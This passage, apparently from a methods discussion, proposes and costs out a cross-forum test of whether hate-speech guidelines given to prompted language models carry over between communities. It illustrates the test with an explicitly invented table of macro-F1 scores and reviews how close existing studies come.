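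Recording which rules apply to each post, as Ruggeri and colleagues propose, could reduce the work, because the same records would give the labels under every guideline. In their small study, recording rules took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 minutes for ordinary labels. Three guidelines would need three ordinary passes, or 180 minutes, so recording rules would save only about 30 minutes, and a longer combined list of rules could eliminate that saving. The method would save more time if the researchers later added guidelines made from the same rules.

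The test should include several models, because the gain from a guideline depends on the model and prompt as well as the dataset. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested three small models. HateCheck's own definition raised Gemma 2's macro-F1 from 75.0 to 82.5 but left Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 almost unchanged. When the prompt also contained the most similar labelled examples, the same definition lowered Gemma 2's score from 87.7 to 84.1.

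### A worked example with invented numbers

The next table shows what the results might look like for the Norland forum, a gaming forum and a political forum. The figures are invented macro-F1 scores for one model, measured against each forum's own labels.

| Posts from | No guideline | Norland guideline | Gaming guideline | Political guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland forum | 0.70 | **0.78** | 0.75 | 0.66 |
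| Gaming forum | 0.72 | 0.74 | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| Political forum | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | **0.82** |

The bold scores are for each forum classified with its own guideline. Subtracting the first column from them gives guideline gains of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.22. If a study reported only these pairs, the political guideline would look like the best of the three.

Elsewhere in the table, however, the political guideline lowers the score by 0.04 on the Norland posts and by 0.02 on the gaming posts. The gaming guideline raises the score by 0.05 on the Norland posts and by 0.03 on the political posts, so a new forum should try it first.

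On the Norland posts, the transfer loss is 0.78 − 0.75 = 0.03 for the gaming guideline and 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12 for the political one. On the gaming posts, it is 0.06 for the Norland guideline and 0.10 for the political one. On the political posts, it is 0.21 for the Norland guideline and 0.19 for the gaming one. The average loss over all six swaps is about 0.12. The average gain from a forum's own guideline is about 0.13, so using another forum's guideline loses nearly all the benefit.

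Now suppose annotators relabel the Norland posts under the political guideline. Against these new labels, the model scores 0.63 with no guideline and 0.81 with the political one. The guideline has then transferred in the sense that the model can apply it to new posts, and the model's low score of 0.66 against the Norland labels reflects a difference between the two forums' rules. If the model had scored only 0.64 against the new labels, the guideline would have failed to help it apply those rules outside the political forum. The original HarMeme score is compatible with either outcome.

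### How close existing studies come

A search found no study that had run this full test. Casanova and colleagues came closest with their definition swap, but they scored all their results against the original labels, so they couldn't tell whether a borrowed definition had failed to convey its meaning or had conveyed a meaning that didn't match those labels.

Melis and colleagues also included a no-definition baseline, but they chose datasets whose definitions share the same basic elements. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it tests transfer only between similar definitions. The cross-dataset tests in *DefVerify* used trained classifiers, not prompted models. They measured how many of another dataset's hateful posts each classifier recognised, and the classifiers did no better when the two datasets had similar definitions.

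Piao and colleagues had people label the same images under five policies, and Korre and colleagues had experts judge the same tweets under three countries' laws. But each study used only one collection of items, so neither could compare a guideline's effect on its own community's posts with its effect on posts from other communities.

Annotation time may be part of the reason. HarMeme's annotators took about 8.5 minutes per meme, including the time to label its target. Three annotators judging 300 memes from each of three datasets under three guidelines would make 8,100 judgements, which would take about 1,150 hours at that speed. The same number of judgements on short text posts would take about 81 hours at the speed of Ruggeri and colleagues' ordinary annotators.

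Researchers could also save time by collecting fresh labels only for posts where the guideline changes the model's answer. A post that gets the same answer with and without the guideline adds equally to both accuracy scores, so it doesn't affect the gain. Definitions changed about 11% of answers in the toxicity experiment, and the HarMeme guideline changed at least 24%, so the 1,150 hours might fall to between 130 and 280. This method measures the gain in accuracy but not in macro-F1, which also depends on how the unchanged posts divide between harmful and harmless.
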